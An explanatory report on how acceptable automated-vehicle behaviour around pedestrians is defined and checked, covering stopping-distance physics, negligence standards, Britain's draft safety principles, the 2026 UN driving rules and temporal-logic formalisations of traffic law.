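# Reasonable behaviour around pedestrians, children and animals: how it is specified, built and checked in automated vehicles

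## Why social judgement is harder to specify than steering

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that can drive itself for some or all of a journey. The hardware and software that does all the driving is called its automated driving system (ADS). An ADS has to control the vehicle, which includes holding a lane, keeping a speed and stopping at a line. It also has to behave acceptably around animals on the road and vulnerable road users, meaning people without a vehicle's protection, such as pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users. Engineers had good instruments and mathematics for control long before anyone built a driverless car, but to specify acceptable behaviour they have had to start by asking what "acceptably" means and whose opinion counts.

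Driverless taxis have made that a practical matter. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week across 15 American markets, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). Apollo Go, run by the Chinese company Baidu, operated in 30 cities by October 2026, including those where it only runs tests, according to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026).

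### The parts of an automated driving system

Engineers usually divide an ADS into four parts. Sensing turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a scanning laser rangefinder) into a list of objects, such as a parked van or a person, each with a position and speed. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. The planner uses those estimates to choose the vehicle's path and speed. Control turns the path into steering angles, throttle and brake pressure. Some makers merge the parts. Tesla, for instance, trains an "end-to-end" neural network on video of human driving, as The Straits Times noted in *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. Such a network still has to do all four jobs, but engineers can no longer look at each one separately.

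Every ADS also has an operational design domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its designers mean it to drive. A regulator can shrink that domain when things go wrong. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding traffic back on Interstate 280. Freeways suit automated steering better than any other road because they have clear lane markings and hardly any pedestrians. In both incidents the cars failed to act on what road workers and police officers wanted of the traffic, which is a different problem from holding a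 lane. Waymo can operate without freeways for a while, but its taxis still have to use streets with people on them.

### Lane keeping as a feedback loop

Lane keeping works like this. A camera finds the lane markings, and software computes the car's distance from the centre of the lane. Call that distance the error, e, and suppose it is 20 cm to the left. The controller steers to the right by an amount that grows with the error, and also with how fast the error is changing, so that the car does not swing past the centre and out the other side. In its simplest form:

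steering correction = −(k₁ × e + k₂ × rate of change of e)

Here k₁ and k₂ are constants that an engineer tunes. A twentieth of a second later, the camera measures an error of perhaps 19 cm, and the controller corrects again.

The arithmetic is crude, but it works because errors are quick to find and fix. If k₁ is too large, the car weaves, and the engineer sees the weave on a plot within seconds and lowers k₁. At twenty measurements a second, an hour's drive yields 72,000 of them, each showing whether the last correction was right. This is why such steering is now an ordinary feature. By July 2026, 70.5% of new passenger cars in China had driver assistance that steers, brakes and accelerates under human supervision, according to an industry-ministry official in Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development*.

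### A person at the kerb

If a woman is standing at the kerb, a step from the roadway, looking at her phone, the sensors can measure her distance to within centimetres, her speed (zero) and the angle of her head, but none of these measurements is an error for the controller to reduce. If she is waiting for a friend, driving past at 30 km/h is reasonable and stopping dead would be odd, but the reverse is true if she is about to cross. The right speed depends on what she intends to do, which no sensor can measure. UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* that the global ADS regulations adopted by a UN forum in June 2026 use a competent human driver as the benchmark, but this does not give the planner a numerical target.

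A lane also stays in place while the car corrects its steering, but the woman may look up because the car has slowed. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles, one of whom pointed out that a pedestrian can take deceleration as a sign that the car is yielding, or even inviting them to cross. So a car that slows only as a precaution may prompt the pedestrian to cross. This also makes it harder to learn from driving records, because if a maker changes how its cars slow down, people near them will behave differently, and the old records will be less useful for predicting what they do.

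Social judgement is also harder to specify because serious failures are rare, which leaves engineers few to learn from. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026 alone, according to state regulator data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Of the crashes involving the company's cars in Los Angeles County this year, around 80% caused no apparent injury and fewer than 1% caused a suspected serious injury, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). These figures cover crashes of every kind, so those that seriously injured a pedestrian must be fewer still. The lane-keeping loop provides feedback twenty times a second, whereas a developer working on social judgement might wait months for a single serious failure.

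Near misses are more common. According to Scripps News in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, a CNN analysis in June 2026 found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly drove dangerously, some coming within inches of pedestrians who were crossing lawfully. Waymo said these were largely isolated incidents. But someone has to decide what counts as a near miss, because a gap of 40 cm is normal when a van creeps through a street market and frightening at 50 km/h. The data therefore already depends on the judgement that engineers hoped to extract from it.

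Pedestrian behaviour also varies from place to place, even within a few blocks. In *unexpected consequences of self driving cars* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks described two neighbourhoods a few blocks apart in Cambridge, Massachusetts. On the narrow residential streets, people cross wherever they like. They often step partly into the road, expecting the second approaching car to stop but not the first. When snow covers the pavements, they walk in the roadway and count on drivers to give them room. In the commercial district, people mostly keep to the marked crossings, step out tentatively and check whether the driver has seen them. They also hold back and wave patient drivers through. A planner tuned to one of these neighbourhoods would make wrong predictions about pedestrians in the other.

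It is also not obvious that a car should copy every local custom. One specialist interviewed by Suryana and colleagues wanted vehicles to adapt to regional yielding habits. Another said that an automated car should still obey the rules at roundabouts where human drivers routinely ignore them.

The people who judge the result also disagree with one another. Two engineers measuring a car's distance from the lane centre will agree, but the 18 specialists did not agree even on the status of traffic law. Several treated obeying it as a strict moral baseline, while one thought a car should match the speed of surrounding traffic, even above the posted limit, where keeping to the limit would add risk. This shows that expertise alone does not settle the matter, but the sample was small and the researchers picked it partly through their own professional networks, so it cannot show how opinion divides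 among the public.

### How a specification fails

A specification states required behaviour precisely enough for engineers to build to it and check against it. "On marked roads, stay within 30 cm of the lane centre" is a workable specification for steering. Behaviour around people is harder to specify, and the difficulty is easiest to see in small invented cases.

Suppose a maker requires its cars to stop for anyone who is on a crossing or walking towards one. A man stands at a crossing with his back to the traffic, easing a pram backwards down the kerb. He is not on the crossing yet, and the software does not classify him as walking towards it, so the car drives on. The specification is incomplete. The maker can add a clause about prams, but it will help only in cases involving prams.

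Suppose next that the maker has two sensible rules: stop for a pedestrian waiting at a crossing, and clear the way for an ambulance with its siren on. On a street with one lane in each direction, a girl waits at the crossing while an ambulance comes up behind the car. Stopping for her would block the ambulance, and neither rule determines which one takes priority. Ranking the ambulance first would settle this case, but it would be the wrong ranking a second later if the girl had already stepped out.

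Such conflicts also arise in everyday driving. Suryana and colleagues showed their specialists a car stuck behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbade overtaking, the opposite lane was currently empty, no safe passing zone was in sight, and the passenger had an important meeting to get to. The law, the cyclist's comfort and the passenger's schedule favour different actions, and a human driver would probably choose one without noticing the conflict. Developers of an ADS have to specify its response in advance, and a fleet will then repeat that response in thousands of places.

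In the last example, a car follows a rule without achieving its purpose. The maker requires at least one metre of clearance when passing a person. A man is walking unsteadily along the icy edge of the kerb, and the car passes him at 50 km/h with exactly one metre to spare. The log would show no violation. But the rule was meant to let a person survive a slip, and it covers only clearance because that was easy to measure. Software that developers tune to raise a score is especially prone to this failure, because the tuning rewards only what the score counts.

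### Stopping distance and injury

What the one-metre rule left out was speed, and for speed there is at least some firm physics. The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed in metres per second, t is the time between the hazard appearing and the brakes acting, and a is the deceleration. The first term is the road that the car covers before it starts to slow. The second comes from steady braking: the car takes v/a seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed over that time, which gives v²/(2a).

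With a quick reaction time of t = 0.3 s and hard braking on a dry road at a = 7 m/s², a car needs about 7.5 m to stop from 30 km/h and 17.9 m from 50 km/h. If a man steps out 7.5 m ahead, the car doing 30 km/h stops just short of him, while the car doing 50 km/h hits him at about 44 km/h. Even an instant reaction would shorten the faster car's stopping distance by only 4.2 m, which is not enough to avoid hitting him.

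Monfort and Mueller (*A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, 2024) analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle struck a pedestrian, at an average speed of 43 km/h. At that speed, a car of median height had a 30% chance of causing serious injury, and a pickup truck of median height, whose front end is 33 cm higher, had a 62% chance. These figures come from a summary by the researchers' employer, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024). Overall, the risk of serious injury reached 10%, a common threshold for a "safe" impact speed, at 24 km/h.

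Pedestrian deaths require higher impact speeds, though there is some dispute about how much higher. *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (2019), a systematic review and meta-analysis, gives an older pooled estimate. The table compares its impact speeds with those from the American study.

| Risk of death | US crashes, 2015–2022 | Pooled studies, 2019 |
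|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 km/h | 37 km/h |
| 50% | 68 km/h | 59 km/h |
| 75% | 77 km/h | 69 km/h |
| 90% | 86 km/h | 80 km/h |

The gap is widest at the low end, which matters most for city streets. Crash databases tend to over-represent severe crashes, which raises the apparent risk. Monfort and Mueller corrected for this by weighting their cases against national crash statistics, while the meta-analysis found signs of publication bias in the studies it pooled. That may explain part of the difference. A German estimate, from a fleet with lower front ends, puts the 10% point even higher, at 56 km/h. The American figures exclude everyone under 16 because a tall bonnet strikes a shorter body differently, so they should not be used to estimate a child's risk.

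On any of these curves, a modest cut in speed before the emergency helps a great deal, but the formula cannot determine when to make that cut. A car that had to be able to stop within 3 m, in case anyone stepped off a crowded pavement, could never exceed about 17 km/h there. One specialist interviewed by Suryana and colleagues observed that a car that put zero risk first might not move at all. A reasonable speed for passing the woman with the phone lies somewhere between zero and 50 km/h, and choosing it means deciding how much delay to accept to guard against something that will probably not happen.

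### Early warnings

Brooks made his observations about Cambridge to warn carmakers and start-ups, which were then debating which level of automation would arrive and when, that he thought they were overlooking the social side. Pedestrians look for a sign that the driver has seen them, and they cannot get one from an empty seat. Brooks expected that driverless cars would have to be "very wimpy drivers" to compensate, with queues of annoyed humans behind them. He also expected some people to tease the cars by pretending to step off the kerb, which they do not try with human drivers because a human might retaliate. A version of the essay appeared in IEEE Spectrum as *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People*. In a later post, *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, Brooks argued that fully driverless cars were much further off than many technologists, journalists and car executives supposed.

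Brooks was closer than the optimists on timing. According to UN News, the UN regulations of 2026 came a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving had failed to come true. But he was too pessimistic about where the cars would run. He expected driverless taxis only in limited parts of major cities where walk signals and firm habits already keep pedestrians and traffic apart. Waymo has carried passengers without a driver in San Francisco since 2022 and in Los Angeles since 2024, on ordinary streets where people cross as they please.

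## Choosing the standard: whose driving counts as reasonable

In negligence, the branch of civil law under which people claim compensation for careless harm, a driver is at fault for taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Courts use this test to decide how much delay a driver should have accepted to guard against an unlikely accident. A driver's inexperience does not lower the standard. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner on her third lesson hit a lamp post and injured the friend who was teaching her, and the English Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent and experienced driver.

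What counts as reasonable care depends on what a precaution costs and what it prevents. The American judge Learned Hand wrote this as a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it and L is the loss if the accident happens. Take the woman standing at the kerb with her phone. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h over a 50 m stretch costs about 2.4 seconds, or one penny if the passenger's time is worth £15 an hour. If hitting her would mean a loss of £250,000, the car should slow whenever the chance of her stepping into its path is above one in 25 million. These prices are invented, and the sum ignores the drivers behind. The answer also turns on P, which nobody knows for this particular woman. Courts seldom do the arithmetic, and simply ask what a sensible driver would have done.

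A court also judges a single event that has already happened, whereas a regulator has to decide in advance whether a vehicle will behave reasonably in events that nobody has listed. The phrase "a reasonable person" is too vague for that.

### The possible standards

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, spent four years reviewing the law on automated vehicles and reported in January 2022. They had asked consultees to choose between three standards. Of the 89 who answered, 24 wanted automated vehicles to be safer than the average human driver, 22 wanted them to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, and five as safe as a driver who does not cause an at-fault crash. The other 38 proposed variations or something else.

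The argument for using the average driver as the standard is that it would put somewhat safer cars on the road soonest. The developer Five AI warned that a higher standard would be hard to meet, and hard to prove, before release, and that the public would lose the benefits in the meantime. But the average includes drivers who are drunk, drugged or disqualified, and the state prosecutes them when they kill somebody. The Commissions pointed out that a fleet held to the average could occasionally cause the same sort of death and still meet its standard.

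The average also depends on which roads, vehicles and country it covers. Motorways are safer per mile than other roads, so a motorway system looks good against a figure for all roads. An automated bus should be compared with other buses, which are much safer than motor vehicles as a whole. Some American states have more than four times Britain's rate of road deaths, so a car could be safer than the average driver there and still make British roads more dangerous.

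The at-fault standard is more demanding than the average and looks easier to measure. ITS UK, a trade body for transport technology, preferred it because courts would in any case have to work out what a competent and careful driver would have achieved. Its weakness is that it depends on how the law assigns blame. If the woman with the phone steps out without looking, a court may well blame her, and a car that was passing her at 50 km/h would then have no at-fault collision on its record. A car that regularly frightened people without touching them would also have none.

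Supporters of the competent and careful driver standard mostly appealed to public expectations. Cycling UK, a charity, wanted a strict version, under which a vehicle should never drive in a way that would lose a learner points in a driving test. Others thought even this was too low. Transport for London asked for driving that is safer than a competent and careful driver's and keeps improving. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) has similarly called for criteria that require a higher level of safety than recent accident data show for the same service or area.

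That leaves a numerical target. Consultees suggested figures from 5% to 75% safer than human drivers, and a number has the obvious merit that anyone can check it. The difficulty is how much driving the check takes. Suppose human driving leads to five deaths per billion miles, which is roughly the British rate. The chance that an equally dangerous fleet covers n miles without a death is

e^(−5n / 1,000,000,000)

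which falls to 5% when n reaches about 600 million. So a maker would need 600 million miles without a single death to claim, with 95% confidence, that its cars were safer than the average. If they really were a fifth safer, showing it would take something like 11 billion miles. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a target based on injuries needs less driving, but still much more than a maker can do in Britain before it has permission to operate there.

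The Commissions concluded that ministers should choose among these standards, because the choice was a political decision about which risks the public would accept. But they wanted the chosen standard to be measurable and to include a comparison with the harm caused by human drivers in Great Britain.

### Britain's draft principles

Parliament narrowed the choice in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the Act, ministers can authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if it can do so safely and legally. The Secretary of State for Transport must publish a statement of safety principles to guide that decision. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that the roads are safer with them than without them.

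The Department for Transport published the draft statement in June 2026 in a public consultation, *Automated Vehicles* (2026). The Act allowed a standard above that of the careful and competent driver, but the department chose equivalence to that driver as the minimum. It argued that nobody had defined a higher standard that could be measured, and that adding to the international requirements would delay the vehicles and their safety benefits. When an earlier government proposed the same benchmark, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

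The ten draft principles are, in brief, that self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road rules;
2. stay under control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively;
4. adapt to road and weather conditions;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for all;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision;
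8. interact safely with emergency services;
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design;
10. take account of the territory where they operate.

Principle 3 covers "potential or existing hazards", and the woman at the kerb is a potential one. She is in nobody's way, but a car that waited for her to move before reacting would fall short of the principle. The principle requires a timely and "contextually appropriate" response, so it does not fix how much the car should slow.

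Under principle 5, a vehicle should signal its intentions clearly and behave in ways that other road users understand. This can conflict with principle 3, because a pedestrian may misread a precautionary slowdown. The draft does not set an order of priority for such cases.

Under principle 6, a vehicle should seek to minimise risk to its occupants and to others, avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group, and limit the harm when something goes wrong. Total casualties can fall even as one group's risk rises, as London's figures illustrate. According to Transport for London's evidence to the Law Commissions, 575 car occupants died or suffered serious injuries in the city in 2019, compared with 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. If automation prevented all the car occupants' casualties but increased those among the other groups by 10%, the total would fall by 7%, although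 people outside the cars would be worse off. Such a fleet should fail principle 6 even though it could pass a test of overall safety.

Under principle 7, vehicles should be "considerate around pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people". In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne, two lawyers at the firm Stewarts, objected that "considerate" is weaker than the careful and competent standard it is meant to serve. Their firm also wanted principle 6 to require active steps to minimise risk, whereas the draft says vehicles should "seek to" minimise it, but the firm accepted that this might be too ambitious for the first vehicles. The criticism of "considerate" seems fair if the word stands alone, since a driver can be polite and still pass too fast. Read together with the duty to interact safely, the word adds something, because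 a car can frighten an elderly man without putting him in danger.

### Why behaviours and not a number

The department considered a numerical target and rejected it for reasons similar to those in the arithmetic above. Britain has no large self-driving fleet to supply the data. Risk varies between types of road, and problems with some police forces' records make local comparisons unreliable. Ministers also need to decide before the vehicle is on the road, when its behaviour can be examined but collision figures are not yet available. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has already worked with the vehicle approval authority to adapt its examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles.

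The department then reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as one. This reasoning is weaker for machines than for people. An examiner can infer a great deal from watching a human candidate for well under an hour, because someone who handles a roundabout sensibly will almost certainly know not to drive into wet concrete. A machine's skills may not be linked in this way, so it could pass every manoeuvre on the form and still fail at something no examiner thought to include. Outcomes therefore also need to be checked after release. The Act provides for this by requiring the Secretary of State to report every year on how authorised vehicles perform, but the draft gives no figure against which to judge them.

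### What the public made of it

The department also commissioned six workshops, in Leicester, Stirling and the villages around Acle in Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. According to the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), 84 people took part. Before the workshops, 37.9% of those surveyed thought "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles. Afterwards 72.6% did, while the share who were unsure fell from 44.8% to 16.7%.

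Part of that rise probably reflects how the organisers explained the phrase. They showed participants a graph that placed the careful and competent driver well above the average one, and the researchers thought this may have won more support than the words alone would have. People accepted the benchmark only once they understood that it was higher than average driving. The sample was also not representative, so the percentages can't be generalised to the whole country.

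The discussions are more useful than the percentages. Participants described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and being considerate and predictable, and hardly ever in terms of casualty rates, which supports the department's approach. But they disagreed about how many people drive that well. Most drivers thought the majority of British motorists were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. One participant in Stirling took the phrase to describe half of all drivers, while others there wanted it to mean the top 5%.

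The researchers also recommended explaining the benchmark as the standard of the very best drivers, whereas the department's consultation paper describes it only as higher than the average, an average that includes drivers who are competent but not always careful, as well as those who are impaired or distracted. A sober, attentive driver would meet the paper's description but might fall well short of the very best.

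### Since the consultation closed

The consultation ended on 9 September 2026. ITS UK had preferred the at-fault standard when the Law Commissions asked, but its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supports the draft as a sensible foundation. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, also backed the benchmark and the choice of behaviours over numbers, but it asked for further guidance and for regulators to apply the principles flexibly and in context. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the department still has to analyse the responses, and Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect. techUK expected a consultation on the rest of the regulatory framework around the turn of the year.

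### The United Nations rules

British officials also wanted to keep in step with the global rules that the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted in June 2026. Those rules consist of two parallel texts. The first, UN Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 treaty whose members include the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. The second, a Global Technical Regulation, falls under a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the Global Technical Regulation as a non-binding template that each country decides whether to adopt.

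Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect about a month after the vote, but under a United Nations (2026) treaty notice dated 30 July, member countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. The earliest it can take effect is therefore the end of January 2027.

Both texts use the same benchmark as the British draft, with the adjectives reversed to "competent and careful". Their more specific duties are also qualitative. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft Global Technical Regulation, lists duties that include not causing a collision, detecting and responding to relevant objects and events, and aiming to reduce the severity of a collision the system cannot avoid. The draft regulation had no numerical performance limits.

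To stop makers from meeting these duties with a car that barely moves, Regulation No. 185 also has a duty not to disrupt traffic unreasonably. British officials proposed guidance on that duty in April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Under the proposal, ordinary driving that makes others adjust their speed, such as joining a motorway or waiting to turn across oncoming traffic, would not be a breach. The duty surely allows a car to wait five seconds for a hesitant pedestrian but not five minutes, though much still depends on how "unreasonably" is interpreted.

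Manufacturers also prove compliance differently than under ordinary vehicle regulation. A conventional braking rule fixes a speed and a stopping distance, and the car passes or fails. The UN texts require a manufacturer to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The manufacturer might claim that its car copes with people emerging from behind parked vans, explain why the situations it chose are representative, and support the claim with simulations, track tests and road trials. The authority examines the argument and can ask for more. The manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system and report serious events once the vehicles are in service. Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the texts rely more on these measures than on strict pass/fail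 criteria, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

This approach suits a subject where nobody can list every situation in advance, but it depends heavily on the assessor. An authority without the staff to probe a weak argument may mistake it for a strong one. The approach also fits poorly with American law, which requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective. Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules, though the text might still influence them.

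### How regulators make the phrase concrete

A manufacturer still has to find out what a competent and careful driver would do. Draft guidance to Regulation No. 185, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats "competent and careful" as a general concept, allows for national differences, and leaves each manufacturer to explain how it has applied the concept. A manufacturer may use a reference driver model, which is a computer model that estimates what a human driver would have done in the same situation. It may also compare behaviours, as Britain proposes, or combine methods. The guidance does not presume that any method is better than the others.

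According to the Department for Transport, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering defining the careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for Dutch driving examiners. Such people can be found, so researchers could in principle put them in a simulator, show them the woman at the kerb and record what they do. A driving instructor at the Leicester workshop similarly suggested that automated vehicles should match an experienced instructor. However, RDW is working on automated lane keeping, a motorway function, so its method has not yet been applied to streets full of pedestrians. Good examiners will also sometimes disagree, and the definition does not determine which of them the car should copy.

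China's mandatory national standard for automated driving systems, GB 44721-2026, adds detail to the UN text. In January 2026, while the UN texts were still drafts, China's delegate told the responsible working party that the national rule built on the draft Global Technical Regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions to fit the Chinese system, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). More detailed provisions generally make compliance easier to check and to enforce evenly, but as the example of the pram at the crossing showed, a precise rule covers only the cases its drafters thought of.

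### A duty of care for the computer driver

All these regulators judge a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. The engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen considered what should happen after a particular crash. In *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), they argued that an ADS should meet the same duty of care as a human driver. For each crash that an automated vehicle causes, a court would ask what an attentive and unimpaired human would have done to reduce the risk. The maker would be liable for the driving if the vehicle did worse than that, and not otherwise.

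Their reason is that fleet statistics are little help in deciding whether to release an automated vehicle now, though a fall in total deaths may show, over years, that society was right to allow such vehicles. That fall can also hide a shift of risk onto vulnerable people, and it does not excuse an individual crash. A driver who runs over a child in plain view cannot offer thirty years of safe driving as a defence.

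The proposal would also change what an injured person has to prove. In a negligent driving claim, a court can compare what the car did with what a driver should have done, whereas a product defect claim can become an expensive argument between experts about software design. In Britain this matters less for compensation, because a 2018 Act makes the insurer directly liable for accidents that a listed vehicle causes while driving itself. It could still matter when a regulator decides whether to impose a penalty.

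Critics can object that the proposal counts the crashes a fleet causes but not the ones it prevents. If a fleet avoided a hundred crashes that humans would have had and caused ten that no human would, its maker would pay for the ten and get no credit for the hundred, which might discourage a technology that saves lives. But the maker does benefit from the hundred, just as human drivers benefit from driving well, because nobody sues over a crash that did not happen.

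### Objections to "careful and competent"

The workshops drew many complaints that the phrase is vague, and one driver in Stirling said there were "15 different opinions about what it means". The usual reply is that the law needs an open phrase because any closed list will miss cases, and that guidance, examiners and eventually court decisions will clarify its meaning. That has worked for human drivers, but the courts took generations, and software developers need an answer before release. The Dutch definition and the demand that manufacturers explain their interpretation are better replies because both give an assessor something definite to dispute.

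The complaint that the standard is too low is stronger than the department's answer suggests. Nobody has defined a higher standard, but nobody has defined this one very precisely either, and the department still accepts it. Its better argument is that if careful and competent vehicles would already be safer than the drivers they replace, every year spent waiting for better ones would lead to avoidable deaths. The strength of that argument depends on how far the benchmark is above the average driver, which the draft does not settle.

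A human standard may be unfair to a machine, which senses its surroundings and fails in different ways. A car with an excellent record may still occasionally make a mistake that any person would have avoided, and its maker may feel that regulators should weigh the whole record. The learner driver's case suggests that the human standard should still apply. The court held the beginner to the same standard as other drivers because the duty exists to protect other people, and pedestrians have no more reason to accept less care from a computer.

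The mismatch can also favour the machine. Suppose a man steps out 12 m in front of a car doing 30 km/h. A careful human who takes 1.5 s to react covers 12.5 m before braking and hits him at full speed. An ADS that reacts in 0.3 s could stop in about 7.5 m. If it didn't brake at all, it would do no worse than the careful human and so would pass a simple comparison of outcomes. It would still fail principle 3, which requires timely action to avoid or minimise harm.

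## Writing road norms as ranked rules a machine can check

An examiner can watch a drive and judge whether the car reacted in time, but a planner has to choose among many possible paths several times a second and can compare them only by quantities it can compute. So developers have to turn each norm into a test that software can run on a path, and decide what the car should do when no path passes every test.

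### From a sentence to a formula

Take the norm "give way to a pedestrian who is crossing or about to cross". The first job is to replace its words with things the car can measure. Here is one attempt, with invented thresholds:

- *walking*: the person is on the marked crossing;
- *about*: the person is on the pavement beside the crossing, within 1 m of the kerb;
- *stoppable*: the car can still stop before the crossing with gentle braking (3 m/s²), which takes about 14 m from 30 km/h;
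- *entered*: some part of the car is over the crossing;
- *clear*: the person is neither walking nor about.

Temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, can join these terms into a rule:

G( (walking ∨ about) ∧ stoppable → (¬entered W clear) )

G means "at every moment of the drive". The symbol ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "if … then". W means "until", but the awaited event may never happen. The whole formula means that, at every moment, if someone is walking on the crossing or about to, and the car can still stop gently, the car stays off the crossing until that person is clear.

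A program can check this formula against a recorded drive or a path the car has not yet driven and return yes or no. A planner usually needs the margin by which a path passes or fails, which signal temporal logic supplies. For the rule "always keep 1.5 m from the person", the score at each moment is the distance in metres minus 1.5. In the standard version, "and" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, "not" flips the sign, and "always" takes the lowest score on the whole path. A path that comes within 1.1 m of the person for an instant therefore scores −0.4, even if it stays much farther away the rest of the time.

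Writing the rule down also reveals a loophole. From 50 km/h, gentle braking takes about 36 m, so if the woman reaches the kerb when the car is 20 m away, the rule applies to a car doing 30 km/h but not to one doing 50 km/h. A planner tuned to obey this formula could avoid the duty by speeding up. The developer also needs a rule that limits the approach speed, and a rule against hitting people that applies whether or not the car can stop gently.

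### Who is "about to cross"?

Most of these terms describe geometry, but *about* depends on what somebody intends. German law has the same difficulty, because Section 26 of its road traffic regulations protects people who "recognisably" want to use a crossing. A German paper, *Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge* (2022), breaks the section into small if-then rules. If the road marking and the sign are both present, there is a valid crossing. If the crossing lies in the car's path and a person recognisably wants to use it, the car must stop in a zone in front of it. The signs can come from a map, but the machine rule still contains the word "recognisably".

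*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) fills that gap by assuming that anyone near the crossing intends to cross. It adds that a legally valid result would need a fuller study of court decisions and other legal sources. *From Specifications to Behavior* (2019) formalises the equivalent duty in the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic, as a ban on any sequence in which the car is on the crossing in front of a pedestrian who intends to cross. This rule also needs the pedestrian's intention as an input from another source.

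Better measurements help only up to a point. The table tries three definitions of *about* on five invented people.

| Person | Wants to cross | Within 1 m of the kerb | Moving towards the road at 0.5 m/s or more | Will reach the road within 2 s at present speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman standing at the kerb, waiting to cross | yes | yes | no | no |
| Man easing a pram backwards at 0.3 m/s, half a metre from the edge | yes | yes | no | yes |
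| Boy running to the crossing at 3 m/s, 5 m away | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Woman standing at the kerb, waiting for a friend | no | yes | no | no |
| Man who has just crossed and stopped at the far kerb | no | yes | no | no |

None of the three definitions matches the second column. Combining the first and third catches everyone who wants to cross, but the car then also stops for the woman waiting for her friend and for the man who has already crossed. A developer can exclude the man by having the car record where he came from. The woman waiting for her friend is harder to exclude because her measurements are identical to those of the woman who wants to cross, so no definition based on position and movement can separate them.

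Head angle and gaze can shift the odds, so a real system estimates the probability that each woman will cross. Someone must then choose the probability at which the duty begins. At 50%, the car will drive past many people who were waiting for it to stop, and at 5% it will stop for many who don't intend to cross. The formula doesn't set this threshold, but it makes the choice explicit, so a regulator can ask why the maker picked that number. A developer can also avoid predicting intention by making the car slow enough that either woman could step out safely, which is the idea behind the safety envelope.

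### Traffic law in temporal logic

The best-known formalisations began with roads where hardly anyone walks. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues in Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich, expresses motorway rules in temporal logic. It draws on the German regulations, the Vienna Convention and court decisions, because national traffic law alone was not detailed enough. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) formalises rules for dual carriageways in the same logic and tests them on a public dataset. The Munich group later covered junctions with signals, signs or neither in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff).

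Translating road rules into formal logic is slow work for people who know both law and logic, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. A 2025 review, *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement*, describes a system called TR2MTL that turns German and Vienna Convention rules into a temporal logic with time limits.

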